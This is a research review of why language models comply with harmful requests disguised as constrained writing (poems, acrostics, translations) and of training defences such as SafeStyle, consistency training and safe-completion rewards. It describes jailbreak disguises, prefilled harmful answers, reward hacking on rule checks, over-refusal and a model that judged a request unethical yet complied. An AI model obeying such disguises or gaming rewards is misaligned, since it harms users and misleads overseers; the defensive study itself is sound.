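Harm can still be detected from a model's activations partway through a harmful answer. For completions, the inference that the model recognises the harm and continues rests on this finding, which applies to these tasks only by analogy.

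For transformation tasks, the evidence that the model recognises the harm and continues is that Llama 2 refused to translate many documents of a kind it was willing to summarise. The simplest explanation is that it could recognise the harm in these documents and that the instruction affected whether it refused. But an instruction placed before a document can also change how a model reads it, so Llama 2 may not have recognised the harm equally well in both tasks.

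The argument is less direct for required styles. Further training on harmless lists and poems made models less safe when harmful requests asked for those styles. Zhao and colleagues found that even training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harm signal, so training on harmless poems probably didn't change it much either. That reasoning doesn't extend to difficult styles, such as Shakespearean English, that weaken refusal without further training. Harmful requests written in verse may be closer to cases where the model misses the harm, because their vocabulary is milder.

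### How far form replaces meaning

The explanation that "form replaces meaning" fits the start of the acrostic puzzle, where Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled a word before it had represented what the word meant. It fits one-letter answers poorly, because a model can't reliably choose the right option without understanding the question. The one-letter rule seems to change what the model does with the meaning. In most other constrained tasks, it is more plausible that the model recognises the harm and continues, but the evidence for this comes from models' behaviour and from their internal processing of other kinds of prompt.

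A direct test would measure the harm signal for the same request with and without a rule about the answer. It would also need harmless requests with the same rule, because adding words changes the activations even when it doesn't affect the judgment of harm. If the rule weakened the harm signal and restoring that signal brought refusals back, the form-over-meaning hypothesis would have good causal support for ordinary constrained tasks. If the signal stayed strong while refusals disappeared, the problem would lie in the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

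## Training on harmful requests in many forms

In several constrained writing tasks, the model probably detects the harm but does not refuse. The natural remedy is to add refusals of harmful requests in those forms to its safety training. The results depend on the other training examples, because a poor mix can leave the model still complying with such requests or train it to refuse harmless poems.

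### How a model can learn the wrong rule

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 harmful requests, all plain questions answered with refusals, and 10,000 harmless requests, 2,000 of which ask for a poem. Two rules fit these examples. One is to refuse every harmful request. The other is to write any poem a user asks for and check only the remaining requests for harm. The rules differ only on harmful requests for poems, which the training data doesn't include.

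A shortcut is a rule that fits the training examples for the wrong reason, such as complying with every request for a poem. If the developer adds 50 harmful requests for poems, each with a refusal, that rule gets all 50 wrong, and the model can no longer fit the data from form alone. Real models don't follow one simple rule or the other, and what they learned about harm in pretraining may carry over to poems anyway. But without such examples, nothing in the safety training ensures that it will.

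Shortcuts can cause over-refusal too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, and that a model can learn to associate refusal with the harmless wording as well as the harmful content. A model that has learned to refuse an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia might become more likely to refuse harmless requests about advertisements or cleaning.

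### Four kinds of example

A developer can rule out the simplest shortcuts by combining two distinctions, between harmful and harmless requests and between plain and constrained ones.

| | Plain | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Write an advertisement for cleaning with vinegar | Write it as a rhyming poem |
| Harmful | Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach mixed with ammonia | Write it as a rhyming poem |

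The model should write both vinegar advertisements and decline the other two, explaining that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Leaving any one of the four kinds out of training allows the model to make a different mistake.

| Missing examples | What the model could wrongly learn |
|---|---|
| Harmful and constrained | Requests for poems are always safe |
| Harmless and constrained | Requests for poems are always dangerous |
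| Harmful and plain | Plain requests are always safe |
| Harmless and plain | Plain requests are always dangerous |

Ordinary instruction-tuning data contains many harmless plain requests, so the last mistake is unlikely in practice. But harmless examples help little if they don't resemble the harmful ones. If every harmless poem were about spring and every harmful one about cleaning products, the model could learn to refuse all poems about cleaning. The vinegar poem is useful because it differs from the poem about bleach and ammonia only in being harmless.

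### What happens when a kind is missing

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, ran an experiment close to this design. They searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for ways users had disguised harmful requests, and found about 5,700 distinct tactics. Some were rules of style, format or genre, while others gave the model a false context. The researchers then had language models apply these tactics to both harmful and harmless requests. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples, with about 50,000 plain requests and about 80,000 disguised requests of each kind.

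They then trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table gives percentages, and its last column comes from a separate collection of jailbreaks that people wrote.

| Safety examples added | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, disguised requests | Harmless disguised requests refused | Unsafe, jailbreaks from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
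| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 66.0 |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 2.0 | 49.3 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 43.7 |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 54.8 | 44.3 |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| Plain and disguised, harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

Two of the predicted mistakes appeared clearly. Models trained only on plain safety examples still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the disguised harmful requests. Models whose disguised training examples were all harmful refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests. No mix made the model refuse many more of XSTest's harmless plain questions (6.4% to 10.4%, compared with 8.4% without safety examples), presumably because the general data covered plain requests well.

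More surprisingly, adding harmless disguised examples made the model safer against unfamiliar jailbreaks (last column), reducing unsafe answers from 44.3% to 16.0% when all the safety examples were disguised. One plausible reason is that if every disguised example is harmful, the model can learn to recognise those particular disguises, which helps little with new ones. When harmless requests come in the same disguises, the model has to consider what the user is asking for. The larger amount of training data may also have helped.

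The very low rates for disguised requests are weaker evidence than the last column, because the disguised test requests came from the same process as the training examples. The tactics also include much more than constrained writing tasks, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit applies to acrostics or required words.

The training had little effect on the model's general ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its score on another such test rose slightly. Adding 2,000 safety examples to the training data helped considerably, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, before the model responded properly to more than 95% of harmful and harmless test requests.

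### Fifty refusals in the right style

A company that adapts a finished model to a narrow purpose needs far fewer harmful requests in its training data. Training on harmless poems makes a model much less safe when a harmful request asks for a poem. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues developed SafeStyle, which adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to 10,000 harmless training examples and rewrites the 50 requests to ask for the same style as the rest. The model is trained as usual to predict the next token of each example answer.

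The table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests for poems changed after training on harmless poems, in percentage points.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| Freezing the layers most involved in safety | +26.8 | +25.3 | +28.3 |
| Adding a safety prompt when the model is in use | +22.7 | +11.2 | +2.1 |
| Safety examples in their original, varied styles | +8.0 | +16.6 | +19.4 |
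| Safety examples paraphrased to resemble the new data | +6.6 | +22.4 | +14.8 |
| Limiting changes to the first few tokens | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| SafeStyle | −5.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

The most informative comparison is between SafeStyle and the same safety examples in their original styles, because only the requested style differs. In all three models, changing the style removed the damage that remained with the original examples. A method from Qi and colleagues, which limits changes to the first few tokens, protected the models almost as well, but they learned less. The researchers measured writing quality by how often a grader preferred a model's answer to GPT-4o's, adjusting for length. Llama's rate rose by 16.6 points with SafeStyle and 12.2 with the limit. When Qwen learned to write legal documents, its rate rose by 29.7 points with SafeStyle and 11.5 with the limit.

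The results for Shakespearean English are relevant to the form-over-meaning hypothesis. Qwen and Llama gave many unsafe answers in this style even before the extra training. SafeStyle reduced Qwen's ASR by 50.5 points and Llama's by 34.0, while the same kind of safety examples in varied styles reduced them by only 13.7 and 6.9 points. A lack of refusals in Shakespearean English can explain this difference, but the difficulty of writing it can't, because all these versions had been trained on 10,000 harmless examples of it.

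The models might instead have learned to refuse anything slightly suspicious in Shakespearean English. Xiao and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. Writing quality on ordinary harmless requests still improved in all three models, so the models were not refusing everything in that style. But these requests seldom sound dangerous, and Qwen improved by only 6.5 points with SafeStyle, compared with 12.2 without it.

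There is little evidence that matching the style helps with other styles. Training Llama on legal documents with no defence raised its average ASR across six styles by 56.3 points. With any of the six defences, the average stayed within 1.5 points of its starting value. SafeStyle did best, but only by a fraction of a point, and the average includes the legal style itself. Its advantage was also small when the training data was an ordinary mix of instructions. On one such dataset, Dolly, varied safety examples lowered the ASR by 1.0 to 5.2 points and SafeStyle lowered it by 1.9 to 5.8. Matching the style seems to matter most when nearly all the new data is in one style.

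### Refusing across several tasks

For transformation tasks, the corresponding step is to train on harmful documents paired with ordinary instructions. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, assembled 2,000 harmful documents averaging about 700 tokens and had a safety-trained Llama 2 write a refusal for each. They mixed between 10 and 2,000 of these with 20,000 harmless instructions, and trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters to maximise

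Σ log p(helpful answer | harmless request) + Σ log p(refusal | task, harmful document)

In some runs, the researchers paired every harmful document with the same task, such as summarising. In others, they divided the documents equally among five tasks. On the hardest task, restoring capital letters, varying the tasks helped more than adding refusals. After training on 500 refusals for that task alone, Llama 2 still processed 75% of harmful documents. After 500 refusals spread over five tasks, only about 100 of which involved capital letters, it processed 30%. Both percentages rose when the researchers used 2,000 refusals instead of 500.

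Training a model to refuse harmful documents in one task also made it refuse more of them in other tasks. After training on 500 refusals to summarise, Llama 2 processed 38% of harmful documents in the four tasks it had not trained on, compared with 54% to 62% after training on any other single task. Fu and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on the most vulnerable task. The results supported this advice for Llama 2 with 100 or more refusals, but for Llama 1 only with 2,000. With 500, summarising was the worst task to train Llama 1 on.

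Llama 1 also began to refuse much ordinary work. After training on 2,000 refusals to summarise, it summarised only 28 of 100 ordinary news articles, while Llama 2 summarised 98. When the refusals were spread over five tasks, Llama 1 summarised 9 and Llama 2 summarised 97. Llama 1 had evidently learned to refuse long documents in general, as expected when the training data has too few harmless documents. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, whose entries are mostly short. The published results do not explain why Llama 2 avoided the problem.

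The example answers are also a problem, because the researchers trained the models to refuse every task on a harmful document, even judging its sentiment, which a moderator might need. More refusals cannot teach a model which tasks to accept, so a better dataset would have the model label such a document, translate a threat for the person who received it, and decline to repair a dangerous procedure.

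### Refusing after a bad start

Qi and colleagues varied the point in the answer where the refusal begins, whereas the methods above all vary the request. In the bleach case, a recovery example might read "For a sparkling bathroom, simply mix – I can't recommend this, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas."

They made 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 2 7B to minimise

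0.2 × average of −log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −log p(original answer | harmless request)

Half the time k was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were before.

When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% before this training to 2.8% after it. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also helped against two unrelated kinds of attack that it had not covered, though less evenly. On the same set of requests, the attack success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for one and from 54.9% to 11.3% for the other. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test is a poor measure of how the model handles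 harmless requests that sound harmful.

This training should help with acrostic puzzles and completions, where the model may begin answering before it refuses, but Qi and colleagues did not test either. They also supplied the start of every answer themselves, and a model that has just solved a puzzle may behave differently.

### Training for consistency

A model that refuses a plain request should also refuse the constrained version. Consistency training uses the first refusal as the target for the second, so nobody has to write new refusals. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of this training at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both start from a plain request and a wrapped one, which is the same request with extra text around it.

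The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the answer. The model answers the plain request, and then trains on giving the same answer to the wrapped one:

BCT loss = −log p(answer to the plain request | wrapped request)

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt:

ACT loss = average of ‖activations for the wrapped request − activations for the plain request‖²

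The average covers every layer, but only the final tokens that both prompts share. If the activations for one token at one layer were (3, 1) in the wrapped request and (1, 1) in the plain one, they would contribute 2² + 0² = 4. The plain request's activations come from the model before training, so the target stays fixed.

Irpan and colleagues trained on between 830 and 1,330 pairs in which the model had refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one. The table gives percentages for two of their five models.

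| Model and training | Unsafe, ClearHarm | Unsafe, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
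| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

BCT made both models much safer, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless disguised requests. The four-way design predicts this mistake, since every wrapped request in the training data was harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would fix it. Some of their other BCT settings made Gemini less safe but also less prone to over-refusal. ACT caused little over-refusal on the disguised requests, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked. The tests mixed wrappers from the training data with new ones, so the results don't show how well the gains extend to new wrappers.

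Training on refusals from an older model often worked about as well as training on the model's own. In the small Gemma 3 4B, the older model's refusals reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while BCT, which uses the model's own refusals, reduced it only to 33.7%. However, the older model's refusals caused more over-refusal on disguised requests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from including disguised requests in the training, regardless of which model wrote the refusals.

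Consistency training assumes that the model should ignore the extra text in a prompt. That assumption suited these experiments, but in a constrained writing task the extra text is part of what the user wants. If a developer trained a model to answer "explain the tides in verse" exactly as it answers "explain the tides", the model would learn to ignore the request for verse. BCT can use the same refusal for the plain and constrained versions of a harmful request, but harmless constrained requests need answers that follow the constraint, so BCT can't supply those examples.

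A newer method could get round this. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, make a model consistent in one chosen behaviour and leave the rest of the answer free. If that behaviour were refusal, the model would answer each version of a request many times, and each answer to the constrained version would earn

reward = −(p − q) × (T − p)

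where p is the refusal rate for the constrained version, q is the rate for the plain version, and T is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when it is plain and 40% of the time as an acrostic. A refusal of the acrostic then earns 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and any other answer earns −0.22. If the model never refuses a harmless plain request but refuses the acrostic version 20% of the time, a refusal earns −0.16 and any other answer earns 0.04. The same rule would therefore discourage both unsafe answers and over-refusal, and the model could still write the acrostic.

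This use is hypothetical, because Imran and colleagues tested the method only on sycophancy, using multiple-choice questions that included a cue pointing to a wrong answer. They trained on one kind of cue and tested on five others, a kind of test that most studies of refusal lack. Rate matching made both of their models less likely to follow the unfamiliar cues. BCT did so in Llama 3.1 8B but not, on average, in gpt-oss-20b. BCT also taught both models to mention the cue less often even when it had changed their answer, which would make the problem harder to notice when reading the model's reasoning. Rate matching mostly avoided this, but it needed 128 answers to each version of every training question.

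All consistency training depends on how the model responds to the plain request. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused in plain form, since the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

### Spreading safety through the network

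No dataset can include every form a user might think of, so some researchers try to make refusal itself more robust. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) describe a way to make a model depend less on the few neurons most responsible for its refusals. They find these neurons by comparing the model's activity on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. During further safety training, they switch the neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, so that other parts of the network have to learn to refuse. They switch all the neurons back on at the end.

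The training data contained no jailbreaks. It consisted of 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 850 to general instructions and 150 to harmless questions from XSTest. The researchers then tested four small models on harmful requests rewritten in ten ways. The average attack success rate fell from 42% to 13% in Gemma 2 2B, from 48% to 18% in Llama 3 8B, from 53% to 33% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 69% to 27% in Qwen3 4B. Over-refusal on 100 other XSTest questions stayed at or below 4%, though the models had trained on questions of the same type. Scores on four of five tests of general ability changed by less than 4 points, and scores on the fifth, a test of truthfulness, rose by 9 to 14 points.

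These gains on unfamiliar prompts are encouraging, but they may not come from switching off neurons. The extra safety training might account for much of the improvement. The researchers trained a version without the switching-off step and found it much weaker against an attack that disables safety neurons, but they did not report how it handled the rewritten requests. An older method, Circuit Breaker, did slightly better than theirs on those requests in Llama 3 8B (16.1% against 17.8%, where lower is better). The benefit for constrained writing tasks is also uncertain, because the five kinds of rewriting that the main results list separately are role play, misrepresentation and appeals to evidence or authority.

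Spreading refusal more widely may make it harder to correct. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three more common training methods on three models. They looked for refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. The first and last aims may well conflict, because refusal that is hard to remove by changing a few neurons may also be hard to correct when a model starts refusing harmless poems.

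## Training models to reason about meaning and grading the whole answer

Models learn from example answers and also through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same request, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check exactly whether the first letters of four lines spell WAVE. Deciding whether the lines would help someone do harm requires judgment, which takes more resources and is sometimes wrong, and no program can do this exactly. A developer who mainly rewards what is easy to check may get a model that writes excellent acrostics but is no better at judging whether their content is harmful.

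### Rewards for following the rule

The best evidence for this worry comes from research on verifiable instruction following, where programs check whether answers obey the rules in a request. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It is a set of 300 requests with 58 new kinds of rule, such as using two statements for every question. They also trained models with a reward based only on whether answers followed the rules. After this training, the IFBench score of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its scores in maths and general knowledge fell by less than 2.5 points, so it kept most of its abilities.

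Pyatkin and colleagues describe a model that was given a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include "physical", "shoulder" and other unrelated words. The model wrote the required words in bold, over and over. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was supposed to encourage.

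A difficult rule can make any answer worse. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be a poor recipe, so quality could drop after training because the model is obeying the rule. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) provide a way to test this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained three small models, two of them both with and without written reasoning, and had another model rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request. On average, rule-following rose from 27.0% to 44.9% and quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on requests where the model had followed the rule both before and after training. The difficulty of the rule cannot explain that drop, because the model could already obey it while giving a better answer.

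Large commercial models have the same weakness. When a request required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4. Its answer passed the check, but three judges gave it an average quality rating of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule.

In these cases, the models follow the required form instead of writing a meaningful answer, and the reward is a likely cause. But neither study tested harmful requests, so the implication for safety is uncertain. A model that answered a harmful request with only the required words would not help a wrongdoer. The danger is a model that learns to put the rule before everything else and can still give a full answer.

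Both teams tried to repair the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus when a second model, trained on people's preferences, rated the answer highly, and a penalty when it did not. Tülu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but its IFBench score was only 30%. Yoon and colleagues started from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a rule c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

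The first factor is whether the answer obeys the rule, which the program checks. The second is how natural the answer would be for the same request without the rule, which the usual reward leaves out. Rewarding the second factor directly taught a model to repeat predictable phrases, and its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The team therefore took two reference values from the original model's answers with and without the rule. They gave a small bonus only when the second factor fell between these values, and cancelled the reward when it exceeded the upper one. Rule-following then rose to 34.6%, with quality at 4.6.

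This bonus would not protect refusals. An answer earns it only by obeying at least one rule, and a refusal usually obeys none.

Program checks and a model's judgment can also support each other. *VerIF* (2025) combined both in one reward. Removing the judge model lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 74.7%, even though programs can check every rule in that benchmark.

### Making safety a condition

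A developer could add a safety score to the reward, but the way the scores combine matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks for a four-line advertisement for cleaning with bleach mixed with ammonia, and the first letters must spell BATH. The model could refuse, or it could keep to the form and write something safe:

*Bleach should never meet ammonia.*
*A toxic gas forms when they mix.*
*Take one product and read its label.*
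*Have a window open while you scrub.*

Suppose form has a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and each score is either 0 or 1. The last column of the table uses a different rule, reward = safety × (0.3 + 0.7 × form), so an answer that scores 0 on safety gets a reward of 0 regardless of its form.

| Answer | Form | Safety | Weighted sum | Safety as a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement that spells BATH | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
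| Advertisement that does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safe verse that spells BATH | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The dangerous advertisement earns more than twice as much as the refusal under the weighted sum, but nothing when safety is a condition. The safe verse should score best because it gives the user as much as possible without the danger. If a refusal earned just as much, training wouldn't push the model to try anything else, and over-refusal would probably increase. The refusal still needs some credit, but multiplying safety by form alone would give it zero, the same as the dangerous advertisement.

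Giving safety more than half the weight would correct the ranking in the table, but training could still go wrong. Many methods compare each answer with others to the same request:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for form and 0.6 for safety, and the model writes eight unsafe advertisements, four of which spell BATH. Those four score 0.4 and the other four score 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. Training then makes the unsafe advertisements that spell BATH more likely. If an answer must be safe to score at all, all eight score 0 and the group has no effect on training. But the model can't learn to refuse from a group without any refusals, which is one reason developers usually teach safe answers by example first.

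Recent research uses several versions of this idea. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), an answer earns 1 if it meets both the safety and helpfulness criteria that apply to the request, and 0 otherwise. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes training a model to be helpful while keeping its probability of refusal high for every unsafe request and low for every safe one. *HIPO* (2026) reports that after constrained training of this general kind, a model given a safety prompt refused 8.6% of harmless requests, compared with 28.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

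### Reasoning about written rules

A reward scores a model's answer without including the reasons for the score. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), models fail partly because they must answer immediately and partly because they must infer the safety rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules directly and trains the model to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI used it for its o-series, its first reasoning models.

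The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, have the model answer requests, and keep the good answers along with the reasoning that refers to the rules.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules for itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that can read the rules.

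People do not have to write any of the answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering XSTest's harmless questions. Safety training often improves one of these but worsens the other. The company also reported that the training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of request.

If the form-over-meaning hypothesis is right, this method should help, because the model works out what a request means before writing the answer. But the method also adds new safety examples, written rules and a new reward, and the models in the comparison differed in many other ways. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about meaning.

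The method is less reliable when a small model learns from a stronger model's reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on reasoning from several larger ones. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. The students could often judge harmful requests correctly, but not consistently. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each one, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on one try drew safe answers more than half the time.

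Their unsafe answers also stayed closer to what the original model would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose the one of the eight answers whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. This lowered the attack success rate by a relative 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They describe the loss in performance as minimal, but scores fell by 7.6% in maths and 11.4% in general knowledge.

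### Grading what the answer contains

A model trained to decide between complying and refusing may rely heavily on how a request sounds. OpenAI's researchers found that o3, which the company had trained with deliberative alignment, gave full technical details when a request was worded neutrally but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) responded by changing what the training rewards. Safe-completion training grades the answer itself, first on whether it is safe and then on how helpful it is within that limit.

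The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and a useful alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1, and the graders read the request and the final answer together. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative, so a well-explained refusal can also earn a high reward. Safety is 0 for a severe violation and between 0 and 1 for a minor one. An answer about illegal activity violates the standard if it would make harmful action materially easier. For example, an overview of common ways to steal cars is acceptable, but targeted instructions are not. If the user openly states a harmful aim, the model should decline to give even general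 information.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model that differed only in this part of the training. The version trained with safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. In a separate comparison, people who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of cases and the other version more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also trained with safe completions, had a similar advantage over o3, although those two models differ in many other ways.

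GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the answers were scored. The automatic grader gave 1 point out of 4 for a bare refusal and 2 for a refusal with safety advice, so any model trained to add advice would score higher. The human ratings are better evidence because they did not depend on that scale.

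This approach is attractive for constrained writing tasks mainly because rewording a request or adding a rule about form does not change whether the answer is dangerous. A model trained this way should have less reason to treat a harmful request as harmless just because it asks for a poem. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, and the reward has two weak points that could matter.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores makes safety a strict condition only for severe violations. A borderline answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.3 gets 0.3. The method also depends on the grader recognising harm in whatever form the answer takes. If the grader misses harm in stories as often as the HarmBench classifier did, training will reward harmful stories.

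*ALTSTEER* (2026) later applied the same idea without retraining. It describes adjusting a model's internal activity as the model answers, so that it still refuses the same requests but explains why and suggests alternatives.

### What safety training can cost

Safety training may cost reasoning models some of their ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. In one set of examples, the reasoning was always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", while in the other, SafeChain, it was long and specific to the request. The table gives percentages, with accuracy averaged over three difficult maths and science tests.

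| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After learning to reason | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short, fixed refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then refusals with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Learning to reason made the model much more accurate and much less safe. The short refusals restored its safety but left it less accurate than before it learned to reason. The long refusals reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer harmful answers.

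An example from Huang and colleagues shows a problem with how they define safety. They asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and counted it as a violation when the original model answered and as a success when the copy trained on short refusals declined. But subtitlers, language learners and moderators all have good reasons to ask that question, and the answer is in any large dictionary, so declining is over-refusal. Neither training set contained harmless requests, which makes this mistake likely, and they did not measure how often it occurred.

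The size of the tax also varies. In the same study, training on short refusals lowered the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model on a science test by 15 points. Kim and colleagues (2026) trained that model on the same refusals in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, and its average on maths and coding tests fell by only 0.3 points. The choice of test evidently matters, and details of the training may matter too.

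In and colleagues also investigated why reasoning models comply so readily with harmful requests. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, reasoning models had near-perfect scores, almost as good as those of ordinary models, yet they gave far more harmful answers. The researchers suggest that training on maths and code teaches models a habit of understanding a problem and then solving it, without deciding whether to solve it. Prompting the models to consider harm first was not enough. One model wrote that a request was unethical and then went ahead because the user had asked.

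That example is hard to explain as a failure to recognize harm, because the model wrote the correct judgment and still gave the request more weight. The detection scores are less conclusive, because a model that can identify harm when asked may not do so while working on a task.

The remedy is to train models on 1,000 examples that include the missing step, a judgment of whether the request is harmful. About 900 of the requests are harmful. In each example, the reasoning begins with a restatement of the problem, followed by one sentence on whether the request is harmful and why, and then either stops or continues to a solution. The table gives percentages for two of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models. The rate of harmful answers is averaged over six sets of requests, over-refusal is measured on XSTest, and accuracy is for maths and coding.

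| Training | Harmful answers, 7B / 8B | Over-refusal, 7B / 8B | Accuracy, 7B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 83.5 | 0 / 0.4 | 72.6 / 58.1 |
| Short, fixed refusals | 6.8 / 10.6 | 29.2 / 18.8 | 55.8 / 54.1 |
| All three steps | 14.3 / 4.8 | 31.6 / 14.0 | 69.5 / 59.8 |
| Without the harm assessment | 31.5 / 15.6 | 18.8 / 19.8 | 71.5 / 59.4 |
| All three steps, 3,000 examples | 10.4 / 4.7 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 70.5 / 58.7 |

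Adding the harm assessment cut harmful answers by more than half in both models. But training without it still achieved about 75% of the full method's reduction in harmful answers in the 7B model and 86% in the 8B model. Training on short refusals, which involve no assessment, made the 7B model safer than the full method did. Learning to refuse therefore seems to explain more of the gain in safety than learning to reason about meaning. However, the models kept more of their ability when they were trained to reason.

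When none of the 1,000 training examples were harmless, the 7B model refused 84% of XSTest's harmless questions. When 500 were harmless, it refused 2% but gave harmful answers to 73% of the harmful requests. Training on 3,000 examples avoided most of this trade-off, much of which may therefore come from small, unbalanced training sets.

### When the reasoning does not match the answer

Training a model to reason about harm is useful only if the reasoning affects the answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and answer differed in safety. They counted reasoning as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and turned away from it, or if a classifier judged the whole text safe. They then checked whether the answer was also safe.

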